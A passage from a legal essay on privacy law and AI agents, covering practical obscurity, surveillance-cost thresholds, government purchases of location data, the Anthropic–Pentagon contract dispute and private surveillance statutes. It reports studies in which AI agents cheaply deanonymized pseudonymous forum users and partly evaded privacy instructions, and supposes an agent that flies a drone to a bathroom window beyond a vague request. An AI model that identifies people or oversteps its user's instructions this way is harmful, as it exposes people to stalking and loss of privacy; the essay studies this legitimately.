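The Supreme Court protected this kind of difficulty in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whom a Pennsylvania commission had linked to a business dominated by crime figures. The FBI compiles rap sheets from information that local, state and federal agencies send it, according to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee for Freedom*. The correspondent could have found arrest information at local courthouses, according to Free Speech Center's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, but he wanted the record the FBI had already compiled.

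The requesters sued in 1979 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the FBI released the files of two of Medico's brothers after they died but kept refusing to release his. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the FBI under an exemption for personal privacy. The case brought practical obscurity into this area of law. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, defines it as the notion that details in criminal court records can be so hard to find that a person has a privacy interest in keeping collections of them from disclosure.

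The ruling supports the view that a compilation can deserve protection even when each piece of information in it is public. But it concerns only what a federal agency must hand over. CBS could still send someone to every courthouse in Pennsylvania, and the ruling would not stop an AI agent from searching every online court database and assembling much the same rap sheet in an afternoon.

Agents may even weaken the reasoning. If anyone can easily find the scattered records, those records are no longer practically obscure, and a court could decide that little privacy remains to protect. Judges can avoid that result only by explaining why the obscurity was worth having. One reason might be that an old arrest should not come up in every job interview, and that remains true however easy the search becomes.

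### Restoring the old balance

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) argues that American judges have often changed the rules when investigation became easier. Kerr imagines a Year Zero in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers may watch people in public and question them, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and ordinarily a warrant to search a home. These rules give the police a certain amount of power, and new tools keep changing it. In Kerr's account, judges restore roughly the old level of power by tightening the rules when a tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosening them when a tool makes it much harder to get.

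The telephone let conspirators plan a crime without travelling to a meeting, where an officer could have seen them. Kerr thinks judges react only to changes that transform police power. That may be why they never required a warrant to use a flashlight, although it lets officers see what darkness would have hidden.

Kerr later argued that the Supreme Court had adopted equilibrium-adjustment as its method. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that he cites *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California* (2014), which generally requires a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that the theory explains many of the Court's cases poorly. He also considered it a form of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted, and thought it had all of that view's problems. Kerr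 (2012), in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, replied that judges need not return to 1791 and can use any period before the change in question. That answers the charge of originalism, but it lets judges choose the starting point, which can decide the case.

The theory is harder to apply to the resident and her neighbour, because no rule like the Fourth Amendment requires courts to maintain a balance between two households. Agents also help both police and suspects. If suspects use them to hide evidence, Kerr's theory could justify giving the police more freedom in some cases.

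### The price of following someone

Justice Alito wrote in *Jones* that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following someone for weeks was expensive. He gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani supplied some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) and proposed a rule based on them.

The estimates in the table use prices from 2009 to 2013 and start with the pay of an FBI agent, about $50 an hour including benefits. Following a car covertly takes about five agents in five cars, so that somebody can cover each route the driver might take. At roughly $5 an hour to run each car, the total is $275 an hour. A beeper like the one in *Knotts* reduces the team to two agents in one car. A GPS tracker takes four hours of agents' time to install and remove, plus a fee of about $40 a month. The police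 paid the carrier to track a phone.

| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper, two agents in one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

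Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. Over 28 days, tracking someone with a beeper costs more than a third as much as following them with five cars, so the beeper passes this test. GPS fails because it costs about 1/295 as much as the beeper. Its low cost also makes mass tracking possible. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people with teams of five would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the FBI employed.

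The rule matches the results in *Knotts* and *Jones*, but this is weak evidence for it because Bankston and Soltani derived the threshold from those cases. They admit that a threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary and say that cost need not be the only factor. Better evidence is that their rule would have protected phone location data for any length of time, twelve years before *Chatrie* rejected a two-hour grace period, though the Court reached that result without calculating any costs.

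Their figures leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing what the police collect. Review adds little to the cost of GPS tracking, because a computer can easily plot the readings on a map, but it is most of the cost of using a camera. A year of continuous video from the resident's window lasts 8,760 hours, and paying someone $50 an hour to watch it at normal speed would cost $438,000. An AI agent that did the job for $43,800 would cross the tenfold threshold, and no household would pay anything near that. The agent makes the recordings usable even if the camera is no cheaper than before.

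### What an agent can find out for a few dollars

The best evidence of how much agents lower these costs comes from attempts to identify people who write under pseudonyms. Earlier researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film profiles, but they needed data in a uniform format. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used ordinary posts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

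In one experiment, researchers gave an AI agent a summary of what someone had written on Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked it to identify the writer by searching the web. They chose 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages so that they could check the answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the summaries. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. It usually gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

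Lermen and colleagues think the same work could take a human investigator hours. At $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani use, even one hour would cost at least twelve times as much as the agent, enough to cross Bankston and Soltani's threshold. The comparison is rough because Lermen and colleagues did not give the profiles to human investigators. But they stress that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is in cost. This is very close to the situation in the five-step argument.

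For larger tests, the researchers built a system that matches one set of profiles to another. A model extracts telling details from each person's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, and a model picks the likeliest match or declines to answer. They measured recall, the share of people the system matches correctly, at a setting where 90% of its answers are right. When the system matched LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts, recall was 68% with 1,000 accounts to choose from and 55% with 89,000. A method adapted from the Netflix work had a recall of 0.1% on the larger set. The researchers also split Reddit users' comments into earlier and later halves, a year apart. The system correctly matched 67% of the halves, compared with 0.4% for the older method.

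The results depended heavily on how much people had written. When the researchers tried to link users' comments across different film forums, recall was only 8.5% overall. It was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Most of the people in the tests were also probably easier to identify than average, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to hide. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to unmask forum users who really were pseudonymous. They did test the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They judged that it identified nine, but could not be certain.

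In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models in October. They generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they knew the correct answers. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, using only their training. But when Wen and Li tried to match all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews to people, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The people behind the artificial interviews all had public pages for an agent to find, which many of the real interviewees may not have had.

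Lermen and colleagues conclude that a pseudonym no longer gives meaningful protection. That seems right for people who write often about their work and their town, but too strong for someone who has mentioned a single film. Even so, a low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. At a 3.4% success rate, someone who tried to identify a million people would succeed with 34,000 and probably misidentify some of the others. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, this would cost between $1 million and $4 million.

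Wen and Li also found that the obvious safeguards work poorly. They removed names of places, organizations and the like from a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. Telling agents to respect privacy worked better, cutting accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it during its search. The provider might then still have the name in its records, even though the user would not learn it.

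### Cheap searches also do good

Outlawing observation just because it is cheap would also outlaw many useful searches. A reporter could use an agent to collect the scattered court records that CBS wanted in one place. A tenant could ask one to read every housing case involving a prospective landlord, and a shopper could have one sort thousands of complaints about a builder by type. Few people could afford to pay someone else to do this work, so the savings often matter most to people with the least money.

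Surden anticipated this objection. The old obstacles hindered good uses as well as bad ones. Paper files, for example, slowed down both reporters and identity thieves. He therefore recommends a principle of least constraint, under which society restricts only conduct known to be harmful and permits everything else the technology allows. A court could keep its files searchable but remove social security numbers, which few legitimate readers need.

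His answer is less helpful when the same fact has good and bad uses. The tenant's agent searches court files for landlords who often evict people. A landlord's agent can search the same files for applicants whom earlier landlords took to court, including applicants who won their cases. Both searches have become easier by the same amount, so a rule based on how easy a search is would treat them alike. A legislature could instead regulate what the landlord does with the result, for example by forbidding him to reject applicants because of cases they won.

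### Does the law owe anyone an inconvenience?

People usually keep the benefits of better tools. A lawyer who buys a search engine doesn't lose the right to read public judgments because she can now read more of them. In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court declined to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficient policing and object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits. Their reply is reasonable for the police, who can arrest people, but less convincing for the resident, whose camera gives her information about her neighbours but no official power over them.

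Private people also need to know in advance what they may do. If a fall in cost could make the window log unlawful without a new statute, the resident could not tell when that had happened. For private conduct, then, it is better for legislators to reconsider a permission when costs fall than for courts to use falling costs as a test afterwards. Judges have more reason to act on their own in police cases, because they already have to decide which searches are reasonable.

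Even then, Kerr advises judges to wait until a technology and its uses have stabilized. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), when telephones were still fairly new, the Supreme Court allowed the police to tap them without a warrant, and it did not change course until *Katz*, 39 years later. Kerr argues that legislatures can respond more flexibly in the meantime, and that they are less likely to try once a court has ruled. But AI agents may keep changing for a long time, and people whose movements or identities an agent reveals before the law changes cannot get their privacy back.

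### Prices keep changing

A cost threshold needs a baseline. Sprint's phone tracking cost an eighth as much as GPS, so it would not cross a tenfold threshold if GPS were the baseline. Bankston and Soltani avoid this problem by treating GPS and phone tracking as one generation of technology and comparing both with beepers. AI models and prices change so often that it would be hard to say where one generation of agents ends. If each new version cost a third as much as the last, none would cross the threshold alone, although three together would cut the cost by a factor of 27.

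Comparing every agent with an unaided person would solve that problem, but almost any software would then fail the test, including an ordinary search engine, since a search costs far less than a tenth as much as a trip to a library. Prices also reflect business decisions. T-Mobile charged 93 times as much as Sprint for the same 28 days of tracking, and a person's rights shouldn't depend on which carrier they use.

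Courts have a similar problem with the rule in *Kyllo*, which protects homes at least from devices that are not in general public use. By 2011, Kerr noted, shops were selling heat-sensing thermometers for about $50, and it was no longer clear that the police needed a warrant to use a thermal imager. Falling prices could therefore end protection under *Kyllo*, although they would strengthen it under Bankston and Soltani's test.

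A limit on the amount of surveillance would stay the same as surveillance got cheaper. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. Officers would then have to choose their targets, as they did when surveillance was expensive. A legislature could adapt the idea to agents by limiting how many people an agent may try to identify in a month. Users could get round that limit by running several agents, unless it applied to the user rather than to each agent.

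### One search can be worse than a million

Neither a price nor a cap measures harm. A violent man needs only one address to find his former partner, while thousands of agents might read a million public pages to compare kettles without hurting anybody. Bankston and Soltani put the cost of operating a cell-site simulator, which imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones, at about $105 an hour because two law-enforcement agents must drive it around. It therefore passes their test, although it also collects information from bystanders' phones. They add that tracking a person inside a private space can still violate the Fourth Amendment whatever it costs.

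High costs never gave the former partner much protection from someone determined, who could always have hired a detective. A cheap agent adds to the danger by helping people who would not have hired one. But the search is dangerous whoever carries it out, so a law against it should apply to the man, the detective and the agent alike.

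## Does a government's legal authority pass to the AI it uses?

A government agency can often learn the same facts about someone by ordering a company to hand over its records or by buying them. Under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police conduct a search when they order Google or a phone company to produce location records, and a search ordinarily requires a warrant. Federal agencies believe they need no warrant to buy similar records from a data broker, a company that compiles and sells personal information. An analyst may then read whatever the agency bought, but it is less clear that the analyst's permission covers an AI agent that combines the records of everyone in the country.

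Much of this data starts on phones. A broker called X-Mode paid developers to put its code into their apps, including a weather app and a Muslim prayer app. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to military customers, according to a brief by two civil liberties groups (ACLU and CDT, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The brief also describes Locate X, a product that US Special Operations Command bought. Its users can draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow any of those phones elsewhere. In *Chatrie*, the police got a warrant before asking Google for similar data.

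In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying phone location data for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the American part. Several military agencies have also bought internet traffic records that can show which sites people visit. The FBI's director has confirmed that the bureau buys location data, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2026). Buyers outside law enforcement include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It paid $420,000 for data from tens of millions of phones to monitor curfews and visits to schools, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026).

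No federal statute clearly forbids these purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government may demand from companies that carry or store communications, but it does not cover data brokers. The permission to buy therefore rests largely on the absence of a prohibition, as does the resident's freedom to watch her street. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, calls it an open question whether the government may buy location data "like any private-sector entity". An agency that says it may is already claiming an ordinary customer's permission for itself, before any permission passes to its AI.

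### One file or everyone's

The argument that the AI uses the same permission is that analysts may already do this work with software, so a faster program should make no legal difference. The agency holds the records lawfully, its analysts may read any of them, and they have combined sources for decades. Long before language models, intelligence agencies used software such as Palantir's Gotham to merge location, financial and social media data into an account of someone's routines and contacts.

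Older software could link two datasets only through a detail that appeared in both, such as a name or telephone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that language models can identify people from the content and style of their writing, as the experiments on pseudonymous forum users showed. The models can also read reports and transcripts that nobody has sorted into categories. An analyst can now start from a trait instead of a person, by asking who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest against immigration raids or to organize an anti-abortion rally.

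Analysts' time used to limit this work. An analyst who spent one hour on each of about 340 million Americans would need roughly 170,000 working years, so agencies had to choose whom to examine and usually needed a reason for the choice. With an AI agent that examines everyone, an agency no longer needs the analysts' time or a reason to choose one person over another.

The Pentagon's own rules do limit the purposes for which its intelligence staff can collect information about Americans. A 2016 manual lets them intentionally collect "publicly available" information, which includes information for sale, if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. That could justify buying the records of a suspected foreign agent, but probably not profiling every schoolteacher in Ohio.

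But agencies have stretched such words before. A provision of the Patriot Act let the government demand records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The National Security Agency used it for years to collect records of nearly every domestic phone call, on the theory that a small fraction might prove useful later. ACLU and CDT expect agencies to make a similar claim about AI, that they need all the data because a model might find a hidden pattern anywhere in it.

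### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This became a practical problem in a 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to drop either exclusion. Under the Pentagon's proposed term, Claude would inherit the department's legal permissions, because it could do for the department whatever the department may lawfully do.

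Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that if any AI-driven mass surveillance is legal today, that is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can assemble these records, which may be harmless individually, into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at massive scale.

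This is the argument from falling costs, and it has the same weakness of assuming that lawmakers would have forbidden the practice if they had thought about it. Congress has considered agencies' purchases of records. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban many of them, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei's claim is stronger for AI analysis of the records than for their purchase, because Congress has never decided what an AI may do with records an agency already has.

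The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that law and Pentagon policy both barred it, so a contract needed no further restriction. If he is right, accepting Anthropic's exclusion would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But the Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier setting the terms, so its refusal does not show that it was planning such surveillance. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael's view that a private company should not control the military's rules and policies.

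That objection is strong because voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company, and a company allowed to veto surveillance could also veto a lawful rescue mission. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it is free to choose another supplier. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well intentioned, should be writing these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, attributed the dispute more to personalities and politics than to policy.

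A company's exclusion also applies only to its own product. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. One was OpenAI, which says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance. Axios reported around the start of March that the deal did not explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced an amendment prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. That covers Amodei's example much better, though its protection depends largely on what counts as "intentional". The ACLU and CDT warn that an agency could buy a worldwide dataset knowing it includes Americans and still claim it did not collect their data intentionally.

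The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancelled its contracts, and Anthropic sued in two courts. Law & Crime reports that a federal judge in California found the broad measures against the company "illegal and baseless" in August 2026. On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court does not appear to have answered by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

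### What "mass domestic surveillance" covers

Amodei said that mass surveillance may be legal and Parnell said that it is illegal, but both can be right if they mean different things by the term. Just Security points out that the official assurances depend on an unstated assumption that buying data is not surveillance, because the government forces nobody to hand anything over. Under that definition, an agency could hold a year of location records on most American adults and truthfully deny conducting mass surveillance. Amodei's main example of mass surveillance is those same records after an AI has combined them.

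"Domestic" is just as uncertain. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and many of those foreigners write to Americans. The government does not call this domestic surveillance, although it keeps the Americans' messages for years and lets analysts search them. Anthropic's exclusion may have had a similar gap. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and the ACLU and CDT, whose brief supported Anthropic, cite reporting that the company had not objected to its models being used on information collected under the act. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models weaken the rules meant to protect Americans in these programmes.

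"Mass" could refer to the number of people whose data an agency holds or the number it examines. The same uncertainty affects geofence warrants.

A definition based on results would avoid much of this. If an agency can find out where nearly any American slept last Tuesday, people have the same reason to worry regardless of whether it demanded the records, bought them or collected them while watching foreigners. But such a definition could also cover the census or the tax authority, which hold data on almost everyone for good reasons. It would need to distinguish keeping records for the purpose that justified collecting them from combining them to learn something else.

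The ACLU and CDT also object to "all lawful uses" because the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful. Government lawyers privately approved the warrantless wiretapping that began after the attacks of September 2001, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect an agency of watching them have trouble suing, because they usually cannot prove it and the government can invoke state secrets. An AI that inherits the government's permissions therefore operates under the government's own interpretation of them, at least until a court can review it.

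### What *Chatrie* may mean for purchases

The Supreme Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether agencies may buy location data, and its wording supports arguments on both sides. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes Justice Kagan's statement that a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of a phone's location. That expectation should not disappear because a broker has a copy. But she also wrote that police intrude on it "when they demand the information", and an agency that buys the data is not demanding it.

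Scholars had already disagreed about whether the government may buy location data without a warrant under *Carpenter*. Orin Kerr argued in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) that it may, whereas Rahbar argued that buying the data violates *Carpenter*. The intelligence agencies have put forward several theories, including that the seller can consent to the sale, at least if the person the data is about isn't there to object.

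Consent of that kind has limits. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, and paying the clerk probably would not have changed the result. But the clerk was free to tell the police when the guest came and went. An agency will argue that a broker can share its records just as the clerk could share what he remembered, while critics will argue that the records are like the room, which the clerk had no right to let the police search.

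Under *Chatrie*, location records are somewhat more like the room. The majority refused to treat people as having given up their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways, and tapping "allow" in a weather app is an ordinary use. Justice Gorsuch's property theory could go further, since the valet in his comparison may not sell the car. But he relied on Google's terms, and users of an app whose terms permit sharing with partners may have a weaker claim.

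Kerr now reads the decision as depending on a technology's capability for long-term surveillance. On that reading, the payment should make no difference. The Federal Trade Commission found that one broker was collecting more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones. Such a database can reveal people's past movements much as Google's could. Brokers often list phones without names, but the first batch of data that Google gave the police in *Chatrie* had no names either.

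Government purchases of data from brokers are also hard to challenge in court. Because a broker is a private company, its data collection is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, so a challenger has to show that the government's purchase is one. When *End-Running Warrants*, a law journal note, examined this problem before *Chatrie*, no court had ruled on whether the purchases were constitutional, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. Agencies can therefore keep treating *Chatrie* as a rule that applies only when they demand data, and the people whose data they buy will rarely find out that they have grounds to sue.

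### If only a machine reads the records

An agency could also argue that its AI observes nobody until a human looks at the result. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made this argument in the *Washington Post* in 2005, after the press revealed the warrantless wiretapping. He wrote that computers would first sift intercepted data for names, addresses and phone numbers of intelligence value, and that this sifting could not invade privacy because a computer is not sentient. He argued that it protects privacy, because it keeps most messages from reaching an officer.

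This is partly true. Spam filters scan people's email every day, and few users feel watched. The Supreme Court's decision on drug-sniffing dogs rests on a related idea, that an inspection which reveals only contraband does not expose anything innocent.

Matthew Tokson drew a very different conclusion from a similar premise in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011). He argued that people keep their privacy in information that only automated systems have handled, because no human has seen it, so an email that passes through a provider's computers should stay protected against the government. The Supreme Court had reasoned the other way in *Smith v. Maryland*, where it refused to treat automatic telephone switches differently from a human operator. It would be odd for a government to rely on both *Smith* and Posner, because it would be treating the phone company's machine like a person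 who learns private information while denying that its own machine does the same.

Posner was describing software that looked for names and numbers. An AI agent can read a message, infer the writer's politics and rank the writer against a million others. It may also be able to act on the result by adding a name to a list or opening a case. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) gives the example of a model that infers someone's ties to a mosque from visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its posts and their phone's location during services. The agency would then hold a conclusion about that person's religion even if no official opened the file.

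A final human review may add little protection. Customs and Border Protection uses a program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags suspicious vehicles for agents to stop and search. The agent sees the flag but not the journeys that led to it. Guariglia warns that officials short of time may simply approve the software's output, and Just Security adds that they may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after relying on incorrect face recognition results.

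A defender of Posner could reply that these harms come from the stop or the arrest, and that the law should regulate those. That reply works when the person learns of the decision and can contest it, but it works badly for a watchlist, because people may not know they are on it and can rarely challenge it.

The Pentagon's 1982 intelligence rules counted electronic data as "collected" only after someone had processed it into intelligible form, while the 2016 manual counts information as collected when an intelligence unit receives it. An agent that can explain the contents of a million messages has made them intelligible, so its work would arguably have counted even under the older rule. A workable test is whether the machine keeps or passes on a conclusion about an identifiable person. An agent that marks someone as a likely protester meets this test even if nobody has read the entry, while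 a spam filter that discards an advertisement does not.

### Proposed limits

Most of the proposals in Congress concern how agencies get data.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Bans buying certain data that an agency would need a warrant to demand | Passed the House 219–199 in 2024; the Senate never voted |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 | Ends warrantless purchases and adds warrant rules for Section 702 | Pending in July 2026 |
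| SAFE Act of 2026 | Ends warrantless purchases and requires an order to read Americans' messages found under Section 702 | Introduced; apparently not enacted |
| Intelligence agencies' framework on commercial data, 2024 | Asks each agency to identify and protect sensitive purchased data | Agency policy |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Requires national security AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law | Issued 5 June 2026 |

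Supporters hoped to attach a ban on purchases to the renewal of Section 702, but Congress failed to agree and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that Congress enacted none of these reforms. Collection under Section 702 could continue despite the lapse, because a court had approved it until about March 2027. The data market never depended on that law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill from October that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors.

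The agencies' own rules leave most decisions to the agencies. The 2024 framework does not list location data as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' information or reveals a "pattern of life", and which safeguards to apply. Just Security notes that the framework does not address whether language models make those safeguards less effective. A dataset that reveals no pattern when an agency buys it may reveal one once an AI agent combines it with another, so an assessment made at the time of purchase can be out of date within a day. The presidential memorandum replaced more detailed rules from 2024 and gave no details, though a fuller framework was due in September.

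A ban on purchases would remove much of the data, but an agent could still combine records that an agency had obtained in other ways, such as visa files, intercepted messages and public posts. The SAFE Act shows how hard it will be to write limits on the analysis itself. According to The Washington Times (2026), the bill would require a court order before the government reads Americans' messages that a Section 702 search returns, but not before it runs the search. That is close to Posner's distinction between a machine that sifts messages and a person who reads them. Unless the bill treats an AI agent's reading as the government's, an analyst could learn what the messages say from an agent's summary without a court order.

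## What may a private person watch and compile through an agent?

Government agencies need legal authority to watch anyone, but a private person may watch whatever no rule forbids. The Fourth Amendment does not bind the resident at her window, so any limit on her year-long log has to come from tort law, statutes about cameras and faces or, if she lives in Europe, data protection law. Several of these rules already treat looking with one's own eyes differently from recording with a device or compiling information.

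### Watching one person too closely

In the 1960s Ralph Nader, a car safety campaigner, was about to publish a book criticizing General Motors. He alleged that the company tried to silence him by having people follow him, question his acquaintances, tap his telephone and send women to entrap him. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals had to predict which of these acts would count as an invasion of privacy in the District of Columbia, where most of them allegedly happened.

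Chief Judge Fuld wrote for the majority that gathering information about someone is a wrong only if the investigator behaves intrusively and seeks confidential information that "normal inquiry or observation" would not supply. Tapping Nader's telephone therefore invaded his privacy, but questioning his friends did not, because he took the risk that they would talk.

Watching Nader in public was usually lawful too, but the majority accepted that surveillance can become "overzealous". One of the company's men had allegedly followed him into a bank and got close enough to see the denomination of the notes he was withdrawing. Nader's presence in a bank did not give anyone the right to find out how much he withdrew, but he would have had no claim if he had let any casual observer see the notes.

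The same limit should apply to an agent that reads a cash machine's screen through a camera across the street. The neighbour would find the year-long log harder to challenge, because each entry records something she showed to every casual observer. She could argue that the pattern in the log is not available through normal observation, since nobody normally watches a street for a year. But she would also have to show that the resident behaved intrusively, and a camera on the resident's own windowsill is much less intrusive than a man standing at her shoulder.

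Judge Breitel, who agreed only with the result, came closer to covering the log. He thought that "extensive or exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous" could arguably invade a person's privacy, and that acts that are not wrongs individually may together amount to one. This is close to the mosaic theory, applied to private parties 40 years before *Maynard*. However, the other judges did not have to accept his view to decide the case, and he was discussing an alleged plan by a giant corporation to silence a critic. The resident has no plan against anybody. A court that gave weight to motive might excuse her because she records everyone alike, even though recording everyone is what makes her log so revealing.

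### From "enhancing device" to "any device"

California's legislators wrote a more exact rule in 1998, after Princess Diana died in a car crash while photographers were chasing her. The California Civil Code's *Section 1708.8* (2019) bars a person from trespassing to photograph or record someone's private or family life in an offensive manner. It also bars "constructive invasion", in which a person doesn't trespass but uses a device to try to capture such an image or sound, when she could otherwise have got it only by trespassing. She may owe three times the damages and a fine of up to $50,000, even if she captured nothing.

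The test resembles the Supreme Court's rule on thermal imagers in *Kyllo*, but it doesn't depend on whether the device is in general public use. Using a lens to see into a bedroom therefore doesn't become lawful just because every phone has that kind of lens.

The rule on constructive invasion originally covered only a "visual or auditory enhancing device". The Daily Journal's *AB 2306* (2015) explains that legislators came to see this as too narrow, because a drone with an ordinary camera can get as good a picture as a powerful lens can from far away. Since January 2015 the statute has covered "any device", so courts no longer have to decide whether a device enhances sight or hearing. They compare what the defendant tried to get with what she could lawfully have got without the device.

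That comparison suits AI agents, which often improve on what an ordinary camera recorded. Suppose the resident films a couple at their kitchen table and her agent reads their lips to transcribe their conversation. She could see the couple from the street, but she could have heard them only by walking up to their window. She would probably be liable if a court accepted that a transcript made from silent video is a "physical impression" of the couple. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, because the legislators were thinking of pictures and sound.

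The statute also applies to anyone who directs or causes "another person" to break it, whether or not that person is an employee. This covers an editor who commissions a photographer, but not a user who directs an AI agent, because software is not a person. That usually makes no difference, since the user is then using a device herself, but it could matter when her instructions are vague. If she asks only whether the neighbours are at home, and the agent flies a drone to their bathroom window to find out, it is doubtful that she tried to capture anything private. A human investigator who did the same would be liable himself, whatever his client intended.

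Even with its wider wording, the statute does not cover the street log, because the resident can see the pavement without trespassing. Courts have given little guidance on the statute's limits, and the Daily Journal found few published decisions on them when the new wording took effect.

### A face and a faceprint

A shopkeeper may recognise a customer's face without asking permission, but Illinois restricts the use of software to do the same. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private entity must inform a person in writing and get a written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry, often called a faceprint. If it collects a faceprint without that release, the person can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, without proving any further harm.

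The act's definition of a private entity includes individuals. If the resident lived in Chicago and her agent sorted passers-by by faceprint, she would need a signed release from each of them, which amounts to a ban. This is one of the clearest examples in American law of something a person may do herself but not through her software. She would not need releases if the agent noted only that a woman in a red coat passed at 6.40.

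The legislators reasoned that a person can replace a stolen password but not a face. Unlike a shopkeeper's memory of a customer, a faceprint is also easy to copy and compare with millions of others.

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from public websites, made a faceprint of each face and sold access to the results. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and receive other photographs of that person, with links to their sources. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued in Illinois in 2020, Clearview argued that it had used only photographs that anyone may look at, and that the First Amendment protects the collection and analysis of public information.

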